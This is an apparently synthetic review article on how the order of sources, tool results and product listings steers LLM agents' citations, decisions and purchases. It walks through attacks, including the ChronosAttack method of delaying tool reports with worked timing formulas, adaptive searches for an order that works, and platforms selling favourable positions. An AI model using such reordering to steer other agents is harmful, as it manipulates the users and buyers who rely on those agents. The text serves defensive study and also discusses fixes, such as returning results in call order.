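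Position has the most effect when nothing else favors either source. When one source was about the wrong product, the on-topic source won decisively in five of the models, even though it came second in half the trials.

### In real searches, most of the advantage disappears

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, started from an agent's own searches. They gave 130 everyday questions to an agent running GPT-5.4, which could search several times before answering and received five results per search. It finished 129 of them and read a median of 12 different documents per question.

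The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first reached it at the top of a search result, 66.0% of those in second place, 54.0% in third, 49.8% in fourth and 42.8% in fifth. Rank may not explain this 42.3-point gap between first and fifth place, because search engines try to put the best pages first, and the agent might have cited those pages just as often from fifth place.

To separate the two explanations, Selvam and Ghosh looked for pairs of documents that had arrived in the same search result and supported the same fact. They selected the pairs without seeing the documents' ranks or whether the agent had cited them. For each of 113 pairs, they replayed the recorded search with the two documents in each order and had the model regenerate only the final answer. They also varied the format of one document in each pair, the target, showing it either as plain prose or as structured text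 with headings and lists. The rest of the transcript stayed the same. To measure the effect of order, they averaged over the two formats.

One pair of documents came from a question about whether an infrequent traveller should use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry to return to the United States. Both were pages from the US border agency's website, so neither had the better reputation. The model cited the target page once in each text version when it was first, and never when it was fifth. It cited the other page five to seven times in every case.

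Few pairs showed such a clear pattern. On average, putting the target above its competitor raised its chance of getting at least one citation by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9). This was one of 16 secondary tests, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.35). A follow-up test used 56 new pairs with the original text and changed only the order. The effect was 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.4 to +5.4.

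The 42-point gap compares first place with fifth, but the average swap moved a document only about two places. A better comparison for these results is the gap expected from the observed citation rates at the positions Selvam and Ghosh swapped, which is about 20 points. Position would then account for roughly two-fifths of the observed advantage based on the main experiment, and none of it based on the follow-up.

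Larger moves might matter more, but the evidence is thin. In the main experiment, the effect was −3.3 points for swapping neighbouring documents and +30 points for swapping the first with the fifth. The second estimate came from only ten pairs, and its confidence interval ran from 0 to 60. In the follow-up, nine pairs with the same first-and-fifth swap had an average effect of zero.

When the researchers reran 120 of the replays with identical input, the model's decision about whether to cite the target changed in 15% of them. Most of the experiment used a single run for each condition, so this random variation could easily hide an effect of a few points. The follow-up's estimate of zero rules out a large average effect, but an effect of 3 or 4 points would fit both experiments.

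### Why the citation results disagree

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) took eight real sources for each of 100 commercial questions and rotated the list so that every source appeared once in every position. With repeats and different labels, this produced 9,600 answers from two small models. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, an estimated difference of 17.6 points (interval 15.1 to 20.3). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited sources 57–59% of the time in every position.

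| Experiment | What the model read | What the researchers counted | Advantage of the better position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Two matched, invented reviews | First link | Almost always decisive |
| Chen and Koudas, GPT-5.4 nano | Eight real sources | Any citation | 17.6 points |
| Chen and Koudas, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Eight real sources | Any citation | −0.4 points |
| Selvam and Ghosh, main experiment | A full search transcript | Any citation | 7.9 points |
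| Selvam and Ghosh, follow-up | A full search transcript | Any citation | 0.0 points |

Differences in the outcome measured explain much of the disagreement. Only one source can be cited first, and about 86% of the answers in the two-source experiment contained a single link, so the other source usually received none. In Selvam and Ghosh's searches, a typical answer contained 29 citations to six documents, so a document could easily lose the first citation and still receive three later ones.

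Selvam and Ghosh's other measures support this explanation. They also measured each document's share of the pair's citations. With structured text, moving the target above its competitor raised the target's share from 37.9% to 48.4%, and this effect did remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The figures cover only cases where the model cited at least one of the two documents in both orders, so they aren't a reliable estimate for all pairs. Still, they suggest that order can affect a document's share of the citations even when it hardly affects whether the document is cited at all.

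The number of sources also matters. With two sources, one is at the start of the evidence and the other is at the end. In a long search, the top result of a second query comes after everything from the first query, so "rank 1" may be in the middle of the context. Swapping two documents there is a much smaller change than Chen and Koudas made when they moved a source from one end of a list of eight to the other.

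Position also matters less when the sources are more realistic. Vishwakarma and colleagues matched their sources so closely that little besides position distinguished them. Real pages that agree on one fact usually differ on many others. In Selvam and Ghosh's answers, about half of the citations to the target page were for something other than the fact it shared with its competitor. A model that needs those other details has a reason to cite the page wherever it appears.

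The remaining difference is the model itself. Chen and Koudas gave two models the same sources in the same positions, and only one responded to the order. The effect measured on one model therefore doesn't predict the effect on an agent that uses another company's model, or probably even a larger model from the same company.

The two-source experiment shows that an adversary could use order to determine which of two near-identical pages an agent cites when it cites only one, as an assistant that gives short answers with one link realistically might. It doesn't show that reordering would work on an agent that reads a dozen pages and cites half of them, and Selvam and Ghosh's results suggest that it usually wouldn't. Chen and Koudas provide the best evidence of a moderate effect with real sources, but they tested small models reading the sources once, not an agent choosing its own searches.

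Their work on live systems also shows that rank alone is a poor measure of an adversary's power. ChatGPT's search cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of that decline must reflect the pages themselves, because the engine's original ranking still predicted which sources the model would cite when Chen and Koudas randomised the positions. An adversary who moved a poor page to the top would gain only the part of the advantage that comes from position.

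Changing which page a model cites does not necessarily change what it decides. A model can cite a page without having relied on it, and Selvam and Ghosh say that they measured visible credit, not reliance. Both documents in each of their pairs supported the same fact, so an adversary could change the citation without changing the answer.

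## Can the arrival order of tool results steer an agent's decision?

Measuring an agent's decision tests steering more directly than counting citations. Moafi and Vashagh did this in ChronosAttack, released in September 2026 and revised in December. Their agent requests several reports at once, reads them in the order they arrive and then picks an option. The attacker wants the agent to pick a particular option, but can influence the choice only by delaying some of the reports.

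### How a delay becomes an order

Suppose an agent calls four tools in one step, and their reports A, B, C and D are ready after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, the times that Moafi and Vashagh used. If the software adds each report to the context as soon as it is ready, the model reads A, B, C, D. An attacker who wants the model to read D first can't speed D up, so they have to delay the other three until D has arrived.

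To find the smallest delays that work, number the reports in the order the attacker wants. Let tᵢ be the time at which report i is ready, and let g be the gap the attacker leaves between arrivals. The earliest possible arrival times are:

a₁ = t₁, and aᵢ = max(tᵢ, aᵢ₋₁ + g) for each later report

The attacker delays report i by aᵢ − tᵢ. No smaller delay would do, because a report can't arrive before it is ready or less than g after the one before it. With a gap of 1 ms, the order D, A, B, C works out as follows:

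| Report | Ready at | Arrives at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 200 ms | 200 ms | 0 ms |
| A | 50 ms | 201 ms | 151 ms |
| B | 100 ms | 202 ms | 102 ms |
| C | 150 ms | 203 ms | 53 ms |

The largest of these delays, 151 ms, is also the maximum that Moafi and Vashagh report. The agent has all four reports after 203 ms instead of 200, so anyone who monitors only the length of the whole step would see a 3 ms slowdown.

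A gap of 1 ms works only if the attacker can predict when each tool will finish. Real tools' running times vary from call to call, often by much more than 1 ms, so a real attacker would need a wider gap. With a gap of 100 ms, the same order requires delays of 250, 300 and 350 ms. Most software still wouldn't treat the delayed calls as failed, but the whole step now takes 500 ms, which is easier to notice.

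Once the reports are in the right order, further delay gains the attacker nothing. Moafi and Vashagh found that small timing changes sometimes had large effects and that larger changes did not always have larger effects. This makes sense if the model responds to the order of the text and has no other information about when each report arrived.

The paper considers two kinds of attacker. A fixed attacker chooses the delivery order in advance, perhaps guessing that the most favourable report should come last. An adaptive attacker tries different orders, observes the agent's decisions and keeps an order that works. This requires repeated access to the agent or a good copy of it.

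### Large shifts in some models, none that worked on all

Moafi and Vashagh wrote six synthetic decision tasks, including one about a software release and one about planting trees. They tested models including Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra). They ran each order of the tool results 30 times.

In the largest shifts, reordering the reports raised Qwen3's target rate from 0% to 100% on three of the six tasks. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's target rate from 20% to 90% on the software release task.

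Thirty runs is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for shifts this big. Rates of 20% and 90% are 6 and 27 runs out of 30, and their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 10–37% and 74–97%, do not overlap. An observed rate of 0% does not mean the true rate is zero, since a model that picked the target 5% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of never picking it in 30 runs.

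No fixed order moved every model towards the attacker's option. Some models moved strongly towards it, some away from it, and others barely changed. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses could therefore make the agent less likely to choose the option they are promoting.

The adaptive attacker raised GPT-5.6 Terra's target rate from 0% to 60%. So when a fixed order fails against a model, the attacker may only have picked the wrong one. A 60% rate is less reliable than Qwen3's 100%. It would be enough for a supplier who bids for hundreds of contracts, but someone who needs one particular approval would fail two times in five.

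These experiments also show that an agent doesn't have to commit itself early for order to matter. In several cases, Moafi and Vashagh changed the final decision just by rearranging the reports within the text, without the agent building up a view over several steps. Provisional choices may still strengthen the effect.

None of the six tasks had a correct answer, so an agent that switched options had not necessarily made a worse choice, and these target rates are not error rates. The design probably also makes the effect of order look bigger than it would be in everyday decisions. In the two-source citation experiment, position mattered much less when one source was about the wrong product. A release decision may be similarly hard to change by reordering the reports if one of them describes a serious security hole. But many decisions that people hand to agents are close, and in those an outside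 reviewer would have the most trouble seeing that anything was wrong.

### All 24 orders of one task

Four reports can arrive in 4! = 24 orders, and Moafi and Vashagh ran all of them on the tree-planting task. Testing every order, rather than one or two attacks, shows the most that an attacker who controls only the order could achieve on that task, apart from random variation.

The researchers summarised the results with mutual information, the measure that came to one bit in the courier example. It is defined as:

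I(O; C) = H(C) − H(C | O)

Here O is the arrival order of the tool results and C is the agent's choice. The entropy H(C) measures how uncertain someone would be about the choice without knowing the order. It is zero if the agent always picks the same option and one bit if it picks each of two options half the time. H(C | O) is the average uncertainty that remains once the order is known. If the order makes no difference to the choice, H(C | O) equals H(C) and the mutual information is zero.

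On the tree-planting task, the mutual information between order and choice ranged from 0.15 to 0.90 bits depending on the model. For an agent with two options that favours one under half of the orders and the other under the remaining half, 0.15 bits corresponds to picking the favoured option about 72% of the time, and 0.90 bits to picking it about 99% of the time. So the least sensitive model had a moderate tendency to choose differently under different orders, while someone who knew the order could predict the most sensitive model's choice almost perfectly.

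Small samples inflate this measure, because choices differ a little between orders by chance. With 24 orders, 30 runs of each and three equally popular options, a model that ignored order would still score about 0.05 bits. The lowest score is three times that, so it probably reflects a real effect.

However, mutual information measures only order sensitivity, so even a high score doesn't mean that an attacker can steer the agent to the option they want.

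Moafi and Vashagh also ran ablations (tests that change one part of a set-up at a time) on the models' reasoning setting and the number of reports. The agent's developer normally chooses both, and could change them without thinking about security. The number of reports also affects how thoroughly anyone can test an agent. Three reports have 6 possible orders and four have 24, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so neither an attacker nor a defender can try them all.

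### Does agent software pass on results as they finish?

Moafi and Vashagh replayed the same reports to the models in the order that the delays would have produced, without slowing down any live tool. This is a clean way to test how the models respond, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a running agent. That depends largely on whether the agent's software orders results by completion time.

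Documentation from the large AI companies leaves much of the ordering of tool results to developers. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* comes closest to describing the vulnerable design. It tells developers that they don't have to return results in the order of the calls, and that they can run the tools asynchronously and append each result to the list as it completes. Doing so would create the conditions for the attack. An example further down the page tells developers to send the results back in the order of the requests, which would prevent the attack.

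Software from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic uses an ID to match each tool result to its call, so a late result doesn't get attached to the wrong call. The IDs don't stop the attack, which depends on where each result appears in the text the model reads. Arrival order still determines that position unless something sorts the results first.

Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* tells developers to return all the results together in the next message, and marks a separate message for each result as wrong, because separate messages teach Claude to stop making parallel calls. Although the rule isn't meant for security, it prevents one version of the attack, in which the model reads one report per turn and can form a view before the others arrive. The rule doesn't prescribe an order for the results inside the message.

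That order depends on a few lines of the developer's code. Anthropic suggests running parallel calls with Promise.all in JavaScript or asyncio.gather in Python. Both wait for every call to finish, then return the results in the order of the calls, regardless of which finished first. This protects developers even if they don't know the attack exists. A loop that adds each result to a list as its call finishes doesn't provide this protection, and it looks much like the safe version in a code review.

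The sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling* goes through the calls one at a time and adds each result before starting the next, so a delay can't change the order. Developers can also turn off parallel calls, which limits the model to one call per turn. According to a reply in *Should parallel function calling results be returned in the same order*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's system accepts parallel results in any order as long as they are sent back together.

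Many developers use a framework instead of writing this code themselves. One popular framework, LangChain's LangGraph, has a component called ToolNode that runs tool calls in parallel. LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page says it returns a list with one message for each call. A forum answer, *How to use Command in Tool without using ToolNode*, says ToolNode runs the calls with asyncio.gather or a similar function for threads, which should keep the results in the order of the calls.

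| Software | What happens to parallel results | Can a delay reorder them? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Developers may append them on completion | Yes, if the developer does so |
| Anthropic's Claude API | They go back together in one message | Only if the developer's code lists them by completion |
| OpenAI's API, sample code | Tools run one at a time, in call order | No |
| LangChain's ToolNode | Tools run together and their outputs form one list | Probably not |

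Some smaller projects are designed so that arrival order can't steer the agent. Mojentic's *Parallel Tool Execution* describes an agent library that runs tools in parallel but preserves the order of their outputs. Restate, which makes software for recovering agents after a crash, runs tool calls one after another when it works with OpenAI's agent toolkit, because parallel calls could finish in a different order when replayed after a failure.

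A system can still record tool results in arrival order by accident. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a developer reports that LangGraph added tool responses, as they arrived, to a history that several agents were writing to. One agent's message landed between two responses meant for another agent, and OpenAI's system rejected the whole conversation because responses have to directly follow the calls they answer. The developer noticed the problem only because of this error, which would not have occurred if the two responses had merely swapped places.

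The attack can therefore work against some agents that use parallel tools, but not all of them. The most exposed are those with custom code that appends results as they finish and those in which several processes share one history. No survey has counted how common these designs are. The attacker also needs a way to slow down a particular tool, which is easiest for someone who runs one of the data sources.

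### When an agent searches before everything has arrived

So far the agent has waited for every report before deciding. Some agents save time by starting their next search before earlier results arrive. Ren and colleagues studied what happens to those searches when the results arrive in a different order.

They used questions that take several documents to answer, like the one about the two film directors' death dates. For each question, they prepared six documents and left out one that the agent needed, so that it had to search for it. The agent could make one search, which returned five documents from a collection of more than 100,000 paragraphs. The search engine always gave the same results for the same query, so any difference in the results had to come from the agent's decision. The researchers ran each question in eight orders, twice per order, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

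To compare two runs, they measured how little the retrieved documents overlapped:

d(A, B) = 1 − (documents in both A and B) / (documents in either)

If two searches each return five documents and have three in common, the distance is 1 − 3/7, or 57%. If one agent searches and the other answers straight away, the distance is 100%. The researchers then subtracted the same-order baseline for searches, which is the average distance between two runs with the same order.

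When the agent had to choose its search after only two of the six documents had arrived, the excess over this baseline was between 11.6 and 23.8 points in all eight combinations of model and question type. An excess of 20 points would result if order made one in five pairs of runs retrieve completely different documents and had no effect on the rest. When the agent waited for all six documents, most of the excess disappeared.

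The final answers changed too, though not always by much. With DeepSeek, the excess disagreement between answers was 12.1 points on questions that required following a chain of facts and 2.5 points on questions that compared two chains. Two agents can find different documents and still give the same answer, particularly when there are only two plausible answers.

### Why sorting the early results doesn't help

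An obvious fix is to sort the documents before the model reads them, so that arrival order leaves no trace in the text. Ren and colleagues tried this by presenting the first two arrivals together in a fixed order. On DeepSeek's chain questions, the excess disagreement was 21.7 points with sorting and 21.6 points when the agent took notes on each document as it arrived. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they tested sorting on two standard collections of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue:

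| Excess disagreement between searches | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| After two documents, in arrival order | 12.7 points | 11.7 points |
| After two documents, sorted | 12.5 points | 11.2 points |
| After all six, in arrival order | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| After all six, sorted | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |

Sorting fails because arrival order changes which documents the agent has read, not just their sequence. With six documents, the first two to arrive can form 30 ordered pairs. Sorting removes the order within each pair, but 15 different pairs remain. An agent that has read about the film's director will, and should, search for something different from one that has read about its lead actor.

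The averages probably understate how much the order matters. Five of the eight orders in the experiment began with the same two documents, because most of the orders differed only by a swap of two neighbours. The sorting agent therefore read exactly the same text under both orders in 10 of the 28 possible pairs. If those pairs added nothing to the 21.7-point average, the other 18 averaged about 34 points.

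Someone who exploited this would control selection as well as order, even though every document eventually arrives. When Ren and colleagues let the remaining documents arrive after the early search and asked the agent what it would do next, the proposed searches still differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than the baseline across six comparisons. With DeepSeek, much of this difference came from whether the agent proposed another search at all. An agent may be ready to answer if its early search found something useful, but otherwise it still needs more information.

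A second search reduced the harm to the answers but did not remove the dependence on order. On 100 chain questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's excess disagreement over everything it had retrieved was 10.4 points when it made its first search early and 2.4 points when it waited. The version that searched early was slightly more accurate (43.6% against 40.9%), partly because it made more searches, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version that is easier to influence.

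With a single search, waiting sometimes also made answers much more accurate. On comparison questions, it raised the share of DeepSeek runs that found the missing document from 13% to 80%, and the share of correct answers from 60% to 90%. DeepSeek's accuracy hardly changed on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

These experiments had no attacker and measured only how much the searches differed. They show that the agent is sensitive to order, but they didn't test whether someone could steer its searches towards a chosen document. The results do suggest that an attacker might hold back the page that would prompt a search they don't want until the agent has used up its budget. The attacker would have to know which page that was and when the agent was going to search.

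Ren and colleagues also chose when the agent decided, after either two or six arrivals, whereas a real agent's software determines when it can act. An agent that follows Anthropic's rule of returning all results in one message can't begin its next search early, because the model receives no results until the last one arrives. Moafi and Vashagh's barrier, which holds results back and then presents them in a canonical order, causes the same wait. Ren and colleagues propose an alternative, Confluent Evidence Acquisition, in which each part of the agent's work waits only for the documents assigned to it.

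## How far does list position change which product or tool an agent picks?

When an agent shops or looks for a tool, the list it reads contains the options themselves, not just evidence about them, so moving an item up the list can directly change which one it picks.

### Eight products on a shuffled page

The founding experiment, reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), used ACES, a mock online shop built by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 scenarios, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. This let them separate the effect of a product's position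 from that of everything else about it.

They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which economists often use to explain how people choose among several options. It gives each product a score, U:

U = position + badges + b₁ · ln(price) + b₂ · rating + b₃ · ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

The chance that the agent picks a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U over all eight, where U is a product's score. Adding 1 to a product's score therefore multiplies its odds against any other product by e, or about 2.7.

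The fitted scores imply how often an agent would pick the product in each position if the eight products were otherwise identical. Without a position effect, it would pick each one 12.5% of the time.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
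| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models picked products from the top row more often, though the columns they picked most differed. A product in the top left corner would get three times an equal share of GPT-4.1's picks, but slightly less than an equal share of Claude Sonnet 4's.

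The effect didn't depend on the page's layout. When the researchers gave the agents a ranked list as plain text, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

A model update, however, reversed one of the biases. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top. A page arranged to exploit the preview's bias would have helped rival products after the update. Newer models have replaced all three, so ACES is better evidence that position can matter than of how much it matters now.

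### What was the top row worth?

The position scores are easier to interpret as prices. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to a product's score. The price coefficient b₁ is −1.623, so multiplying the price by r changes the score by −1.623 · ln r. The two changes cancel out when:

ln r = 1.224 / 1.623 = 0.754, so r = e^0.754 ≈ 2.13

A seller who moved to the top row could therefore slightly more than double the price without losing sales. The same method gives the top row's value in rating stars. Sellers often have to buy a top position as an advertisement, and the agents penalised products with a "Sponsored" badge, so the last column subtracts that penalty.

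| Model | Price rise that cancels the top row's benefit | Equivalent gain in rating | Price rise, with a "Sponsored" badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 113% | 0.25 stars | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.13 stars | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 0.06 stars | 4% |

Doubling a product's price had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4's choices as lowering its rating by a quarter of a star. Ratings affected these agents' choices much more than prices did, so an adversary could more easily use position to sell something overpriced than something with poor reviews. The advertisement badge cancelled about three quarters of the top row's benefit with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about a tenth with Claude Sonnet 4. Labelling advertisements would therefore protect users of some agents much better than users of others.

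These exchange rates come from choices among products that differed in many ways, and they can mislead in other settings. The researchers kept their price changes modest, so a doubled price may lie outside the range they tested. In a separate ACES test, all eight listings were the same except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. The logit model implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the higher-rated listing about 18% of the time, but the agent picked it about 71% of the time. An agent seems to give a feature far more weight when it is the only one that distinguishes the products.

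### Position decides close calls

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked models to choose between two headphones or two coffee machines matched on price, rating and specifications. They usually added a sales phrase to one product, then raised its price in steps of up to 26% until the model switched to the other. GPT-4o picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the phrase had little influence. Both figures depend on the researchers' mix of phrases and price gaps, so they don't show how often a model would pick the first option in a real shop.

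The pairs with no sales phrase give a cleaner measure, and in these every model almost always picked the first product when prices were equal. For most models that responded to price, the first product lost this advantage when it cost about 3% more or less than that, but for GPT-4o mini the difference had to reach 14%. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B hardly responded to price, and the first product kept its advantage with them even when it cost 80% more.

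A premium of 3% is much smaller than the doubling in ACES. The models and the number of products differ, but the main reason is probably that the paired products differed only in price. In ACES, the products also differed in ratings, reviews and brands, so it took a much larger price change to offset position. The price change needed depends on what other information the agent has.

Buecheler and colleagues also warn that a common way of testing agents can hide position bias. Researchers often show each pair of products in both orders and average the results. An agent that always takes the first product will then pick each one exactly half the time, so it will look indifferent between them.

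Averaging over models can hide just as much. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested a panel of models on lists of five hotels. On average, the models recommended the second hotel 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. Most models showed almost no position effect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected shopping choices mainly when models used less reasoning effort. Some models were biased against items in the middle of the list, and more effort reduced this bias in all of them. Turning down reasoning effort to save money may therefore make an agent easier to steer.

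The first position isn't always the best. *Ranked by Position* (2026) tested a film at every position in the list given to a language-model film recommender, keeping the other films in the same order. The recommender ranked the film highest when it was placed between the start and the middle of the list. For films with a relevance label of zero, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions. An attacker who put such a film first would be giving it one of the worse positions.

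### First offers and long lists

In some marketplaces, businesses reply to the agent with offers, giving it a second list to read. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated such a market. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, wrote to the agents representing those businesses, and paid for one of the offers they received.

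The order of search results had little effect on which business the stronger models picked. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of position. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, picked the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Order mattered least for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

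GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were strongly biased by position in ACES but showed little bias in these search results. One likely reason is that ACES made them buy directly from the list. Here they only had to decide whom to contact, and a weak preference for the first result does little harm if the agent contacts all three businesses, as it was allowed to do.

The figures for first offers aren't comparable with those from ACES, because some agents paid before they had compared the alternatives. In those cases, speed determines which offers an agent considers as well as their order, as it did with the early searches that Ren and colleagues studied. The bias is still easy to exploit, since a business can gain from it just by replying quickly, and a platform could favour a business by delivering its rivals' messages late.

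Longer lists of search results made the agents' purchases worse. In the restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to a hundred cut the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect agents that write to more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get a poor offer first, and then accept it.

Long lists can also strengthen position bias when the agent can see all the options. Lin and colleagues found that models preferred early options in lists of 80. As they lengthened the list from 5 options to 160, this preference grew stronger and the models' accuracy fell. The pattern remained when the numbers on the options were reversed, so the models weren't just favouring low numbers.

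Text length didn't explain the decline either. When the researchers added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt without adding options, accuracy never fell by more than 8.5 points and sometimes rose. The difficulty seems to come mostly from comparing so many options. The tests mainly used open models of modest size on questions with a right answer, so the results may not apply to a strong model choosing a product.

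If they do carry over, shortening the list would make order matter less, but it would give more power to whoever applies the cut-off.

### Are people more biased than models?

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found much less position bias in a long list. They gave 13 models a list of 48 song titles and asked them to choose four songs whose lyrics they wanted to read. Each model made this choice 1,440 times, each time with the titles in a new random order and a different set of musical tastes to represent. Most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini chose titles near the top somewhat more often.

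This task gave the models a reason to prefer some titles over others and let them choose four. The test also included stronger models than most of those Lin and colleagues used. Any of these differences could explain why a list of 48 titles produced so little bias.

The researchers compared the models with participants in Music Lab, an online experiment from the 2000s with a list of 48 songs. People preferred songs near the top far more strongly than the models did. This may be because few people read 48 titles before choosing one, whereas a model processes the whole list.

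The comparison isn't a fair test of people against models, because the people listened to different songs and decided how many to try, while the models read titles and lyrics and had to choose exactly four. A shopper also has less reason than a music fan to stop at the first acceptable item. Still, the result shows that handing a choice to an agent won't necessarily give more power to whoever orders the list, and could reduce that power when the list is long.

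Small biases could still grow if agents' choices determine the order of the next agent's list. In some versions of their experiment, Hashemi and colleagues also showed each model how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Sorting the titles by those counts instead of shuffling them moved the final recommendations further from the model's independent preferences in 12 of the 13 models. The models were told that the list was in order of popularity, so they may have been responding to that as well as to position. Either way, someone who controlled the order for the first few agents might influence many later ones without changing the list again.

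### Choosing between equivalent tools

When choosing between tools, a model may prefer a particular provider wherever it appears in the list. If that provider's tool is always listed first, this preference can look the same as a preference for the first position.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, separated the two preferences by rotating the list. They assembled ten groups of five tools that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each model handled every request five times, with each tool in first place once. The researchers counted how often the model chose each provider and how often it chose each position, then measured how far both sets of shares were from equal:

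δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of tools, and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to provider i or to position i. The result is the share of choices that would have to change to make the distribution even. With five tools, an agent that always picks the same provider scores 0.8 for provider preference and 0 for position bias, because its favourite appears equally often in each position. The scores are reversed for an agent that always picks the first tool.

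| Model | Provider preference | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

An agent that picked at random would score about 0.04 over the 500 runs in each group, so all of these scores are well above chance. If DeepSeek's excess calls all went to the tool listed first, that tool would get about 70% of the calls instead of an equal share of 20%. The measure doesn't show which position gained, but the researchers report that the models favoured tools near the start of the list.

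Across groups of tools, position tended to matter little when a model strongly preferred one provider and more when no provider stood out. An adversary who runs a tool directory could therefore, by reordering it, redirect calls between little-known weather services much more easily than away from a model's favourite. Shuffling the tools would spread the effect of position across them but wouldn't change the preference for a provider.

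Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested newer models on pairs of tools. With identical listings, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini each picked the first tool about 86% of the time, 72 points more often than the second. In an exploratory test with neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-4o also picked the first tool more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time, so a directory that listed a favoured tool first would have made this model less likely to pick it.

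The bias disappeared when there was a clear reason to prefer one tool. If one tool didn't cover the country or language in the request, GPT-5.4 nano's gap between the positions was zero, and it never picked the unsuitable tool. When the listings were equivalent but not identical, the gap was 47 points.

Wang found one case in which the same model's preferred position reversed because of what the listings contained. When one listing combined sales language with a numeric limit too small for the job, GPT-5.4 nano picked the second tool 71 points more often than the first. An attacker who had measured the model's bias on identical listings would have expected it to favor the first tool.

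### The platform controls the position

Sellers can rewrite their listings, but usually only the platform can move them, so it can charge sellers for better positions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated such a market with one platform, six sellers of different quality and a shopping agent. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform learned by trial and error how much weight to give sellers' payments when ranking their products. The sellers learned how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tune their descriptions. They never communicated with the platform or planned anything together.

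Consumer welfare, measured as the quality of what consumers bought minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a market that ranked products by quality. If only the platform learned, it was 27.0% lower. If only the sellers learned, it was 9.6% higher, because the better sellers earned more and could spend more on their descriptions. Position bias was the main cause of the harm. With every other bias in the agent switched off, consumer welfare was still 29.4% lower.

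The shopping agent in this simulation was a formula, not a language model, and it added a bonus for being first, in the top three or last. The results show where a platform's incentives lead if agents have a bias like this, but can't show that real agents have one. Affonso set the position effects to eight to ten times the variation due to quality and price, citing ACES. That seems too high, since in ACES a quarter of a star or less was enough to offset the advantage of being in the top row.

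The formula also treats every agent alike, while real models favour different positions. But Affonso argues that a model's consistency makes it a better target than a crowd of people, whose biases differ. If millions of shoppers use the same model, a platform needs to learn only one bias, though it would have to relearn that bias after each update.

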